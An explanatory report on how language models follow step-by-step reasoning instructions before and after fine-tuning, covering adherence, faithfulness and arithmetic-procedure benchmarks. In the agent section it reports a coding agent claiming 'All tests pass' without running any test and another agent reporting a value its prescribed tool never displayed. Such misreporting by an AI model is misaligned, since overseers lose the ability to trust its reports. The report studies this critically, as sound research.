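# How language models follow step-by-step reasoning instructions, before and after fine-tuning

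## What it means for a model to follow a reasoning instruction

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning instruction tells the model which steps to take before answering, or how to write them. For example, a teacher may want the model to set out the known quantities before calculating, and a shop may want its support software to verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists typical instructions: follow a given sequence of steps, check particular assumptions, avoid certain shortcuts, reason in a particular language, and keep planning separate from computation. The paper also reports that current models often leave out required steps even when the instruction explicitly states them.

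How well a model obeys such an instruction depends a good deal on its training, which runs in stages.

### The stages of training

Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, mostly web pages along with books, papers and code, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents every stage of one model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The resulting pretrained model continues text, and nothing in its training so far has rewarded following instructions. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) points out that such a model might continue a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong, because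 textbooks contain such passages.

Instruction tuning trains a model to carry out requests. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from examples that pair a request with a good response. Special markers separate the two, and only the response tokens count towards the model's error. Many developers add preference tuning, which uses pairs of responses to the same request and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

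Reasoning training teaches a model to write a long reasoning trace, in which it works through the problem, before its answer. The idea grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, which places a few worked solutions in the prompt so that the model writes intermediate steps of its own. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the worked solutions with the sentence "Let's think step by step". That sentence doesn't specify any steps, so a model can hardly omit a particular one. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes reasoning models as having since absorbed this style of prompting. They write out their steps without being asked.

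Instruction tuning and reasoning training are goals, and developers mostly pursue them by two methods, either of which can serve either goal. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example inputs with the desired outputs and train the model to reproduce those outputs token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced disorderly formats and mixed languages. A first round of supervised fine-tuning fixed these problems, and according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the combination became the dominant approach. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras,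 2026), the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, then training on some 200,000 preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts.

Neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning is well suited to correcting a single missing step. Yakovleva and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning on whole traces makes the model imitate many incidental choices in the demonstration, while reinforcement learning usually gives the whole output one score, which does not show where it went wrong. If that score depends only on the final answer, a solution that skipped its check gets the same score as one that included it and reached the same answer.

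### Two meanings of "base model"

Researchers use the term "base model" in two senses. Chan and colleagues use it for a model that has only been pretrained. In studies of fine-tuning, it usually means the model before the experimenters' own training, even if earlier developers had already trained it beyond pretraining. Yakovleva and colleagues, for example, label Qwen3-32B "Base", although it already writes reasoning traces. Ettinger and colleagues use the first sense when they remark that Qwen3-32B has no released base model.

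This difference affects how to interpret results. Developers had already trained the model that Yakovleva and colleagues call "Base" to follow requests, yet it complied with reasoning instructions 13% of the time in a test. That score would not be surprising for a raw text predictor. *CrossTrace* (2026), which presents a dataset of scientific reasoning traces, likewise compares its results with an "untuned baseline" that is actually Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model.

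This report uses three terms to avoid ambiguity. A pretrained model has had no training to follow instructions. The starting model is the one the experimenters began with, whether or not it was already trained to follow instructions, and the tuned model is the result of their fine-tuning.

Even the term "pretrained" is imprecise, and a model's name is a poor guide to how it was trained. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces into a late part of Olmo 3's pretraining to prepare the model for later stages. The stages also don't always come in the usual order. The Instruct version that Karouzos and colleagues studied began from an early version of the reasoning model, and its new training data had the reasoning traces removed. The RL-Zero branch went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

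### One problem and five replies

Suppose a user gives a model this problem. Mira buys twelve items, some of them pens at 3 euros and the rest notebooks at 5 euros. She pays with a 50-euro note and gets 4 euros back. How many notebooks did she buy? The user tells the model to list the quantities, compute, check the result by substituting it into the problem, and give the answer, in that order.

A procedure consists of the required steps and any rules on their order. Some procedures also have branches ("if the check fails, compute again") or a rule for when to stop. The correct answer here is five, because twelve pens would cost 36 euros, Mira spent 46, and each notebook in place of a pen adds 2. Five imaginary replies show when it is easy to judge the steps and when it is harder.

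| What the reply does | Final answer | Omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Lists and computes, then answers without a check | 5 | Yes |
| Writes the heading "Check" with nothing under it | 5 | Yes |
| Mentions the quantities only during the computation, with no separate list | 5 | Disputed |
| Takes all four steps but works out 50 − 4 as 48 | 6 | No |
| States the answer first, then writes the list, the computation and the check | 5 | Disputed |

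Adherence is the degree to which a model's output or actions contain the prescribed steps, done as prescribed. An omission is a prescribed step that applied to the case but that the model did not carry out. For example, if the instruction is to compute again only when a check fails, a model whose check succeeds omits nothing by not computing again.

By this definition the empty heading is an omission, since it names a step that was not performed. A scoring program that searches for headings would miss the omission. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), a study of step-by-step procedures, reports similar outputs from real models, which restated the procedure without computing it and received credit for the steps anyway. It also reports the reverse error, in which models computed the steps but left off the step labels.

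Leaving out the labels is similar to merging the list of quantities into the calculation. The merged version is enough for a user who wanted every quantity used, but not for one who wanted a separate list, perhaps for a colleague to compare with the original problem. The wording of the instruction may show which the user wanted, but often it does not. Merging the computation with the check would be harder to defend. The line 5 × 5 + 7 × 3 = 46 can be used to find the answer by trial or to confirm an answer already found, but a check is supposed to re-examine the answer after it has been found, so one line cannot serve as both.

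The reply with the arithmetic slip includes every step but makes an error in the second, at the start of the computation. The later steps are consistent with that error. Six notebooks and six pens do cost 48 euros, so the check succeeds even though the answer is wrong. Replies that include every step often contain errors. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, only 36.9% of the outputs that the scoring method labelled as exact execution had every step correct.

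The remaining reply gives its answer first. It includes all the steps but in the wrong order, so it only partly follows the instruction. Whether the model omitted anything depends on what the user wanted the steps for. The reply is complete if the user wanted an explanation to read, but steps meant to shape the answer come too late, because a model produces its tokens in sequence and later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. Wei and colleagues tested this order by putting the reasoning after the answer in their worked examples, and the models solved about as many word problems as they did with no reasoning. A reasoning model may also have gone through all four steps in its trace before writing a reply that opens with the answer. A judge then has to decide whether the instruction applies to the trace or to the reply.

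### Accuracy, competence and faithfulness

Accuracy means whether the final answer is right. Four of the five replies are accurate, including both with a clear omission, so a reply can skip a step and still be accurate. *ReasonIF* (2025) includes a real output in which DeepSeek-R1 reaches the correct answer while its trace breaks the user's word limit. Yakovleva and colleagues measured the accuracy of the Qwen3-32B model that complied with 13% of reasoning instructions. It answered 96% of the same tasks correctly, but with the reasoning instruction removed, so the two percentages describe different outputs.

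Competence is whether the model can carry out a step, and a single omission is weak evidence about it. Karouzos and colleagues had versions of Olmo 3 answer problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. On a single attempt, the pretrained model got 56% right and the reasoning model 93%. When one correct answer in sixteen attempts was enough, every version scored between 94 and 97%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the models differ in reliability and that the underlying ability is broadly present in all of them. Their figures concern answers, not steps, but the same caution applies to steps. A model that leaves out the substitution in one reply may include it in the next, or do it correctly when the user asks for nothing else. An omission rate alone cannot distinguish these possibilities from inability.

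Reasoning is faithful if the written trace reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the trace to the answer. If the prompt influences the answer through a shortcut that bypasses the trace, the reasoning is unfaithful, though the trace may still look plausible. A reply can therefore be unfaithful even if it contains all four steps, in order and without error.

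Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which the answer settles. They cut traces off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, well before the end. The jump often came after 13 to 23% of the trace in Google's gemma-4-26B, and after 43 to 68% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Much of the text after the jump was doubts and re-checking.

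A successful check leaves the answer unchanged, so the steady confidence alone does not prove that the re-checking had no effect. In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in the text after the jump, and gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered numbers before the jump. If the later checks had much influence, wrong numbers in them should have changed the answer more often. They had some influence, since the model kept its answer in only 72% of runs when the researchers altered half the later numbers.

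In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read a model's final answer from its internal activations long before the trace revealed it, especially on easy recall questions. But backtracking appeared in the text almost only in responses where the internal signals also showed a large shift, which is another reason not to dismiss written doubts altogether.

The vocabulary in this area is not settled. *ReasonIF* asks how "faithfully" models follow instructions during reasoning, and there the word means adherence.

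### Steps that an agent takes in the world

A chatbot's steps are text, so a judge has only the text to go on. An agent also acts. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes agent systems as capable of planning and of taking autonomous actions that affect real systems. In practice, the model writes a tool call, which is a request to search, edit a file or pay a refund. The software around the model executes the call and returns the result, and the model continues from there.

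A trajectory is the complete record of an attempt at a task, including messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state at the end of the attempt. A flight-booking agent may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

When tool calls are logged, a judge can use them to see whether a model that wrote a "Check" heading ran any check. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records of a coding agent's session: the plan and the closing report, which the model writes, and the log of tool calls, which the surrounding software writes. In one session the model reported "All tests pass," but the log showed twelve actions in which it read files and searched the test code,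 and it never ran a test. The researchers compared 99 claims from such reports with the logs by hand and found a supporting action for 36. They chose the claims from several categories of automatic verdict, so this proportion is not an estimate for agents' reports in general.

A log can also show that a correct result did not come from the prescribed step. *Gym-Anything* (2026) describes an agent told to use a particular statistics tool to evaluate a cluster of disease cases. The agent opened the tool but mistyped one number. Its report still gave the correct value, 0.0307893, which the tool had never displayed. From the report alone, the agent would appear to have followed the user's instructions.

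Anthropic warns against taking this kind of inspection too far. It argues that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order are brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. Yet its own sample test for a refund agent requires a call that verifies the customer's identity. The advice and the example are compatible. An unexpected route is acceptable when the user cares only about a working result, but if the user prescribed the identity check, a refund without it breaks the instruction, even if the customer was genuine.

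Some steps leave no tool call in the log. For example, if a model is told to weigh two possible causes of a bug before editing the code, a judge has to read what the model wrote to check whether it did.

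## Pretrained and instruction-tuned models asked to reason step by step

The simplest reasoning instruction is a request to think step by step. Several teams have given it to models before and after instruction tuning, but most scored only the answers and did not read the reasoning. Their results are therefore much more informative about when the request helps than about whether models follow it.

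### Instructions as text to continue

A pretrained model responds to an instruction with whatever text is likely to come next. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking the pretrained model GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might go on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because on a random web page such a request could easily be one entry in a list of topics. InstructGPT, the version OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a suitable prefix could put GPT-3 into an "instruction-following mode", but human raters still preferred InstructGPT's responses.

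The best prompt wording differs between models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave pretrained models 500 competition maths problems, and another model judged whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the problem appeared in a script in which a user asks a question and an assistant reasons before replying. Qwen2.5 models always answered the bare problem, perhaps because their pretraining data included questions joined to answers. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 38.2% accuracy on five maths benchmarks with the bare problem and 0.0% with the script.

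This also explains why "Let's think step by step" worked on models with no instruction tuning. Kojima and colleagues placed the sentence after "A:", so it was the start of the answer, not a request. Text that starts this way usually goes on to give steps. On GSM8K's school-level word problems, the sentence raised the accuracy of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter pretrained model, from 12.5% to 43.0%. Using worked examples instead raised it to 56.9%.

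Examples can get a pretrained model to write out steps when an instruction does not, because they supply a pattern to continue. After eight problems, each followed by steps and an answer, the most likely continuation of a ninth problem is more steps and another answer, even if nothing in the prompt asks for them. The drawback, described in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), is that pretrained models tend to continue into further questions, so the experimenters had to set strings at which the output stopped.

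Pretrained models do respond to instructions to some degree, however. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) points out that they can partly adapt to a description such as "Translate English to French", and according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), more and more developers add instruction data late in pretraining, as Olmo 3's did. Examples in the prompt do not always fully replace tuning. In *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025), going from 3 to 12 examples cut the gap between the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and its tuned version from 0.76 to 0.48 on a combined score, while a second model, EuroLLM, caught up with its tuned version.

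### Accuracy before and after tuning

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues compared eight pretrained models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026). Each model had twenty attempts at every problem, which counted as solved if any attempt gave the right answer. On GSM8K, the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, first without examples and then with eight worked examples. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

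| Model | Pretrained, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Pretrained, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50 | 84.84 | 83.25 | 85.82 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.50 | 72.02 | 93.25 | 90.07 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.71 | 61.86 | 73.92 | 81.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.65 | 67.93 | 92.95 | 96.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72 | 67.02 | 96.21 | 97.42 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
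| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.59 | 69.90 | 97.12 | 95.83 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |

Without examples, the pretrained version did better in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 32.67 points for Llama3-70B. With examples, the tuned version led in four pairs and trailed by less than four points in the rest. Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuned models depend on examples to produce reasoning that pretrained models produce without them.

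That would reverse the account above, but the two groups of models differed in more than their training. The tuned models had to reply in JSON, a machine-readable format, with one field for the steps and another for the answer. Their twenty attempts used a sampling temperature of 0.05, which is so low that repeated attempts come out nearly the same. The pretrained models wrote freely, and a small separate model picked out their answers. Each of the pretrained models' twenty attempts began with a different first token, which gave them twenty distinct chances to answer correctly. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the same sampling method on the tuned models.

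Some of the scores are also hard to explain by reasoning ability. Without examples, the tuned Qwen3-0.6B beat the tuned Kimi-K2, a model more than a thousand times its size, by 17 points. *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs* (Tang, Ou and colleagues, 2025) reports 96.36% on GSM8K without examples for the tuned Llama-3.3-70B, while the tuned Llama3-70B reached only 58.15% here in twenty attempts. The two releases may differ in ability, but probably not by that much. More likely, many correct solutions were marked wrong because their answers weren't in the expected format. Worked examples would fix that too, since they show the format along with the reasoning.

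The results on other problems are mixed. On Math-500, a set of harder problems, tuning raised Llama3-3B from 29.0% to 67.2%, but the pretrained Qwen3-14B beat its tuned version by 10.8 points under one grading program and by 0.8 under another. Munjal and colleagues also used Math Perturb Hard, which alters such problems so that a memorised solution no longer works. The tuned Kimi-K2 fell from 94.20% to 76.34% and the tuned Llama3-70B from 59.80% to 22.22%. Their table of these drops covers four tuned models and no pretrained ones, so it is not evidence that tuning made the models more fragile.

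On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, six of the eight pretrained models beat their tuned versions when given a step-by-step prompt and no examples. Most of the tuned models scored much higher with this prompt than when asked for the answer directly. Kimi-K2, for example, rose from 38.01% to 70.11%. But each of the eight pretrained models has identical scores under the two prompts, to the second decimal, in every category of calculation. Separate runs would hardly ever agree so exactly, so the figures can't show whether the instruction affected the pretrained models.

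Pretrained models do not always outperform tuned ones. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of real-world statistical distributions, found the tuned version equal or better in every model family. On several tasks, tuning raised the score from zero.

### A step-by-step comment in front of code

Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner design in *Think Less, Code Better*, varying the training and the prompt separately. They gave pretrained and tuned versions of small code models the same programming problems, with and without the comment "# Think step by step before implementing" at the top of the prompt. The table shows the percentage of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark that Qwen2.5-Coder solved in one attempt.

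| Size (parameters) | Pretrained, without comment | Pretrained, with comment | Tuned, without comment | Tuned, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.8 | 23.2 | 64.6 | 49.4 |
| 7 billion | 17.7 | 34.1 | 84.1 | 83.5 |
| 14 billion | 15.9 | 44.5 | 84.1 | 86.6 |

At the smallest size, tuning reversed the effect of the comment, from a gain of 13.4 points to a loss of 15.2. The comment made no significant difference in the larger tuned models, or in DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B with or without tuning, so the reversal is a finding about one small model, not about tuning in general. The design also does not fully isolate the effect of tuning, because the tuned models received their prompts in a chat format and the pretrained ones received plain text.

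Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model treats the step-by-step comment like documentation, which comes before an implementation in ordinary code, whereas a tuned model treats it as an instruction to reason first. Their tests of other comments support the claim about pretrained models. On half of the HumanEval problems, the pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 4.9% with no comment, 15.9% with the step-by-step comment, and 22.0% with "# Use type hints throughout", which concerns only how the code is written. All eleven comments they tried raised its score. Since a comment about type hints can also raise the score, the improvement from the step-by-step comment isn't evidence that the model was following an instruction to reason.

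Output length supports the same conclusion. With the step-by-step comment, the pretrained model's outputs shrank from 317 tokens to 253 on average, although added reasoning would normally lengthen them. The tuned model's outputs grew from 227 tokens to 339. More of them hit the 512-token limit before the code was complete, which accounts for roughly a third of the lost accuracy. Among the outputs that fit within the limit, the share of correct programs still fell from 66.7% to 52.3%.

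So the model that lost accuracy is the one that appears to follow the instruction more closely. Ghoshal and colleagues counted the extra tokens but did not classify their content, so some may have been padding. The wording also mattered, since a similar instruction, "# Plan your solution before coding", left the tuned model's score practically unchanged.

### Requests for the answer alone

Tuned models usually write out their reasoning without being asked, and Tang and colleagues tested what happens when the user asks for only the answer. They rewrote the GSM8K problems with new numbers and settings, to keep memorised answers from inflating the scores, and used two large tuned models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. Both solved about 95% of the problems when given no other instruction. Adding "Let's think step by step" made little difference. With "Please only provide the final answer", accuracy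 fell to 38.43% for Qwen and 46.32% for Llama.

The loss in accuracy grew with the number of steps a problem needed. Accuracy was around 70% on two-step problems and dropped by more than 40 points on longer ones. Llama did better than Qwen on problems of four to six steps because in some outputs it ignored the request to answer directly and worked through the problem anyway. When the researchers began the reply themselves so that only the answer could follow, both models solved fewer than 10% of the six-step problems. Llama's compliance also varied with the phrasing of the request. When told "Answer directly, no thinking required", Llama still scored 86.96%, while Qwen fell to 38.59%.

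Tang and colleagues treat the lost accuracy as a fault and correct it in two ways. One is a standing instruction to apologise for not giving a short answer and then reason step by step. The other is supervised fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, most of which show the same behaviour. On the original GSM8K, fine-tuning brought both models from below 50% back to about 95%, even when the user asked for the answer alone. This restores accuracy but trains the models to break an explicit instruction. The researchers say they rank a correct answer above strict obedience.

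Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a model followed the instruction. A model asked for only the answer may score high because it reasoned step by step anyway, and a step-by-step prompt may leave the score unchanged because the model was already reasoning without it. Checking for either case requires reading the replies.

In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 tuned models for the final answer without any working. On GSM8K, 43% of the replies were longer than 16 tokens, too long for a bare answer. They then used another model to check 2,525 replies from three benchmarks for any step towards the answer that the question did not already state. It found one in 63% of the long GSM8K replies and in at most 1% of the short replies on any benchmark. Its verdicts matched those of two human raters about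 as well as the raters matched each other.

This hidden reasoning distorts the measured benefit of a step-by-step prompt. On numeric Math-500 problems, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gained only 2.7 points from the prompt compared with when it was asked for just the answer, but it had written long replies to 79% of the problems despite that request. The gain was 16.0 points compared with answers that the researchers started themselves and cut off after a few tokens.

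Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, also had a model judge the text before the answer, separating actual inference from restatements and stock phrases. With its built-in thinking mode switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out some inference in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Strictly instructing five models to give only the answer raised the average share of replies that did so from near zero to roughly 40%, and lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

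Even in instruction-tuned models, examples changed replies more than instructions did. When Ariel and colleagues put five questions and answers without working before the test question, the share of long replies on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. With an instruction not to show any working "under any circumstances", the share was still a third. Instruction tuning evidently does not remove the tendency to continue a pattern.

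Both judges checked only whether a reply contained any reasoning, because the prompts didn't specify which steps to follow. A model that reliably writes some reasoning when asked may still skip one of five prescribed steps.

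## Arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps

An experimenter can tell whether a model skipped a particular step only if every step of the task is known in advance. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues designed such a task using arithmetic in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*. Their prompts list simple calculations with known results, so a program can check every value a model writes as well as its final answer.

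### One procedure worked through

Each procedure starts by assigning two numbers, x and y, to the names S1 and S2. Every later step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two existing values and gives the result a new name. The paper's sample procedure has five steps, which go as follows when x = 6 and y = 2.

| Step | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| 2 | S4 = S3 − S2 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
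| 3 | S5 = S4 / S2 | 6 / 2 = 3 |
| 4 | S6 = S5 × S3 | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| 5 | S7 = S6 − S4 | 24 − 6 = 18 |

S4 always equals x, because step 2 subtracts the y that step 1 added. A model can therefore skip step 2, use x wherever S4 is needed, and still return 18. It could skip many more steps, because the whole procedure simplifies to x²/y, which is 36 / 2. Another procedure in the paper simplifies to x times y in the same way. The operations are chosen at random, so some steps are bound to cancel out.

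The prompt forbids such shortcuts. The model must execute the steps in sequence, "without skipping or reordering", and must not optimise them. However, the prompt's output rules contradict each other. One requires the model to show all intermediate steps, and another allows nothing but the final answer between two tags. Panda and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and say they intended the steps to come first and the tagged answer last. A model that returns only the answer breaks the first rule but obeys the second, so it is debatable whether it omitted anything.

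### Accuracy on longer procedures

The benchmark contains 55,000 procedures of 5 to 95 steps, in increments of 10. The researchers also varied the look-back, which is how far back a step's values may come from. At look-back 1, each step after the first uses the previous result and y. At look-back 7, a step may use a result from seven steps earlier. They tested 15 models, ranging in size from a DeepSeek-R1 offshoot with 1.5 billion parameters to Kimi-K2.5 with 1.1 trillion.

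On average, models' first answers were correct for 63% of the 5-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step procedures. Accuracy fell by more than 55 points for six models. A longer look-back also lowered accuracy, though the size of the drop is less clear. The paper reports an average drop of 23.85 points from look-back 1 to look-back 7, but its detailed figures for the ten models that usually wrote out their steps show a smaller one, from 32.4% to 22.1%.

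These averages combine models whose overall accuracy ranged from 1.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct to 60.0% for gpt-oss-120b. Some models can evidently follow long procedures. On one of the easier groups of problems, with starting numbers between 0 and 1 and look-back 1, DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out every step correctly in 99.3% of 2,000 procedures, which included all lengths up to 95 steps. Qwen3-14B did so in 63.3%.

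Part of the decline comes from the difficulty of calculating with large numbers and has little to do with following steps. Longer procedures can produce very large results, up to 10^190 with repeated multiplication. Answers had to match the correct value to three decimal places whatever its size, so one wrong digit in a thirteen-digit result counted as an error. Accuracy was 34.74 percentage points lower on multiplication and division than on addition and subtraction. But accuracy also fell with length when every value in the procedure stayed below 100, from 59.6% on procedures of 5 or 15 steps to 33.6% on those of 85 or 95.

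Many outputs also lacked a readable answer. The share with a readable answer fell by 24.63 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures, and missing answers rose from 28.8% to 43.1% of all failures. An output with no readable answer may still contain correctly executed steps. Other answers were readable but seem unrelated to the procedure. Olmo-3-7B-Think, which scored 2.0% overall, answered 42 to a problem whose correct result was 8. The prompt uses 42 to illustrate the answer format, so the model may have copied it.

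The benchmark can't show how training affects adherence because the researchers did not test any model before and after a particular round of fine-tuning. All 15 models had already been through instruction tuning or reasoning training. Two reasoning models of the same size, OpenThinker2-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 49.0% and 19.7%. Size can't explain that gap, but without scores for their starting models, the results don't show whether fine-tuning caused it. The procedures are also synthetic, with no branches or tools, and the researchers left out commercial frontier models. They do not claim that the effects carry over directly to running code or using tools.

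### Skipped steps and failed steps

A model can reach a wrong answer by skipping a step or by doing it incorrectly. Panda and colleagues first tried to detect skipped steps by counting markers such as "Step 1" and "Step 2" in each output. They classed an output as under-executed if it had fewer markers than the procedure had steps. Every model under-executed more often on 95-step procedures than on 5-step ones. The increase ranged from 2.7 points for gpt-oss-120b to 53.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and averaged about 25 points.

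Counting markers is a poor way to detect omissions, though, because a model can mark a step without computing it or leave a computed step unmarked. The researchers checked 150 outputs by hand and found that the label matched the number of steps actually computed in 132 of them. In most of the others, the model had restated steps without computing them. Of the outputs labelled as exact execution across the whole benchmark, 8.8% contained fewer than half of the required values, and only 36.9% had every step correct. Of those labelled as under-executed, 6.7% contained all the values.

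The labels also cover outputs with no visible steps. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote intermediate values in only 15.5% of its outputs and often returned only the tagged answer. An answer alone doesn't show whether the model carried out the steps, skipped some, or found a shortcut like x²/y.

In a more reliable check, a program compared the first value the model wrote for each step with the result of applying the prescribed operation to the model's own earlier values. Suppose a model working through the sample procedure writes S6 = 22 instead of 24, and then S7 = 22 − 6 = 16. Step 4 contains an arithmetic error, but step 5 is correct because 16 is the right result given the model's value for S6. If the model instead subtracts S5 in the last step and gets 21, it has used the wrong value. If it never writes S4 but goes on to S5, it has skipped a step, even if its final answer is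 correct.

The table shows the first error the program found in outputs from the ten models that wrote intermediate values at least half the time. The figures are percentages of the outputs with visible values.

| Model | No error | Arithmetic error | Wrong or swapped values, or wrong operation | Skipped step | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.8 | 58.4 | 22.8 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
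| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.9 | 35.0 | 19.4 | 13.4 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 19.2 | 46.9 | 23.9 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 47.1 | 35.7 | 12.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning | 33.2 | 57.0 | 7.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 25.3 | 46.6 | 19.1 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 34.7 | 23.4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Magistral-Small | 33.5 | 58.7 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
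| Sarvam-30B | 26.0 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 12.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 23.8 | 31.5 | 41.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Averaged over the ten models, the first error was an arithmetic error in about 42% of outputs and a skipped step in about 6%, so models that went wrong had usually attempted the step. Even for Sarvam-30B, which left steps out most often, the first error was a failed attempt in about 43% of outputs and a skipped step or an early stop in about 31%. Some of the arithmetic errors were only rough approximations. When the researchers allowed a deviation of 1% instead of 0.1%, the share of steps that Magistral-Small completed before its first error rose from 51.7% to 85.1%. The check classifies only the first error, so it misses any steps that a model dropped later.

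As procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, state-tracking errors rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors. This category includes using the wrong values, swapping them, and skipping steps, so the rise does not by itself mean that skipping became more common. The look-back results separate wrong values from skipped steps. With mixed operations, wrong values accounted for 14.8% of first errors at look-back 1 and 22 to 26% at longer look-backs, because the models had more earlier values to confuse. Skipped steps stayed between 6.7% and 8.6%.

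For seven of the ten models, 12 to 20% of examples ended in a correct answer despite a wrong step. This can happen when no later step depends on the wrong value. In one of the paper's examples, the fourth step computes S6 but the last step uses S5, so a mistake in S6 doesn't affect the answer. A model may also correct a value later in its output, but the check uses only the first value written, so the step still counts as wrong.

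The opposite also occurred on that problem, when Mistral-7B-Instruct got the steps right but the answer wrong because it answered before doing the work. It began with the answer 12, went through all the steps to reach 8, and then repeated 12.

### How small errors add up

Even a model that rarely gets a step wrong will often fail on a long procedure. If it carries out each step correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.98, this probability is about 0.67 for 20 steps and about 0.15 for 95.

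*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps at which the probability of success falls to a chosen level s. The answer is ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. A model that gets 98% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 34 steps. Halving the error rate, to 99% accuracy, roughly doubles that length to 69 steps.

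The formula helps to interpret another result from the arithmetic benchmark. In the ten models with visible steps, the share of steps completed correctly before the first error fell from 89% on 5-step procedures to 28% on 95-step ones. A constant error rate of about 4% per step would produce a similar fall, from 89% to about 25%, because a first error at step 25 leaves most of a 95-step procedure uncompleted. The fall alone is therefore no evidence that models get worse as they go along.

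Final accuracy does not fit the formula nearly as well. If independent step errors were the only reason for 63% accuracy at 5 steps, accuracy at 95 steps would be 0.63¹⁹, or less than 0.1%, but the models averaged 20%. Some failures on short procedures had other causes, such as missing answers, which do not necessarily compound with each step. Some strong models also rarely make errors, and they raise the average at 95 steps, where weaker models fail.

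The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed and that a model never recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by having models keep a running total, adding one number per turn from a list in the prompt. They then replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though they counted only whether it had updated the existing total correctly. This happened even to models with more than 200 billion parameters that were nearly perfect when the earlier answers were all correct, so these models' errors clearly weren't independent.

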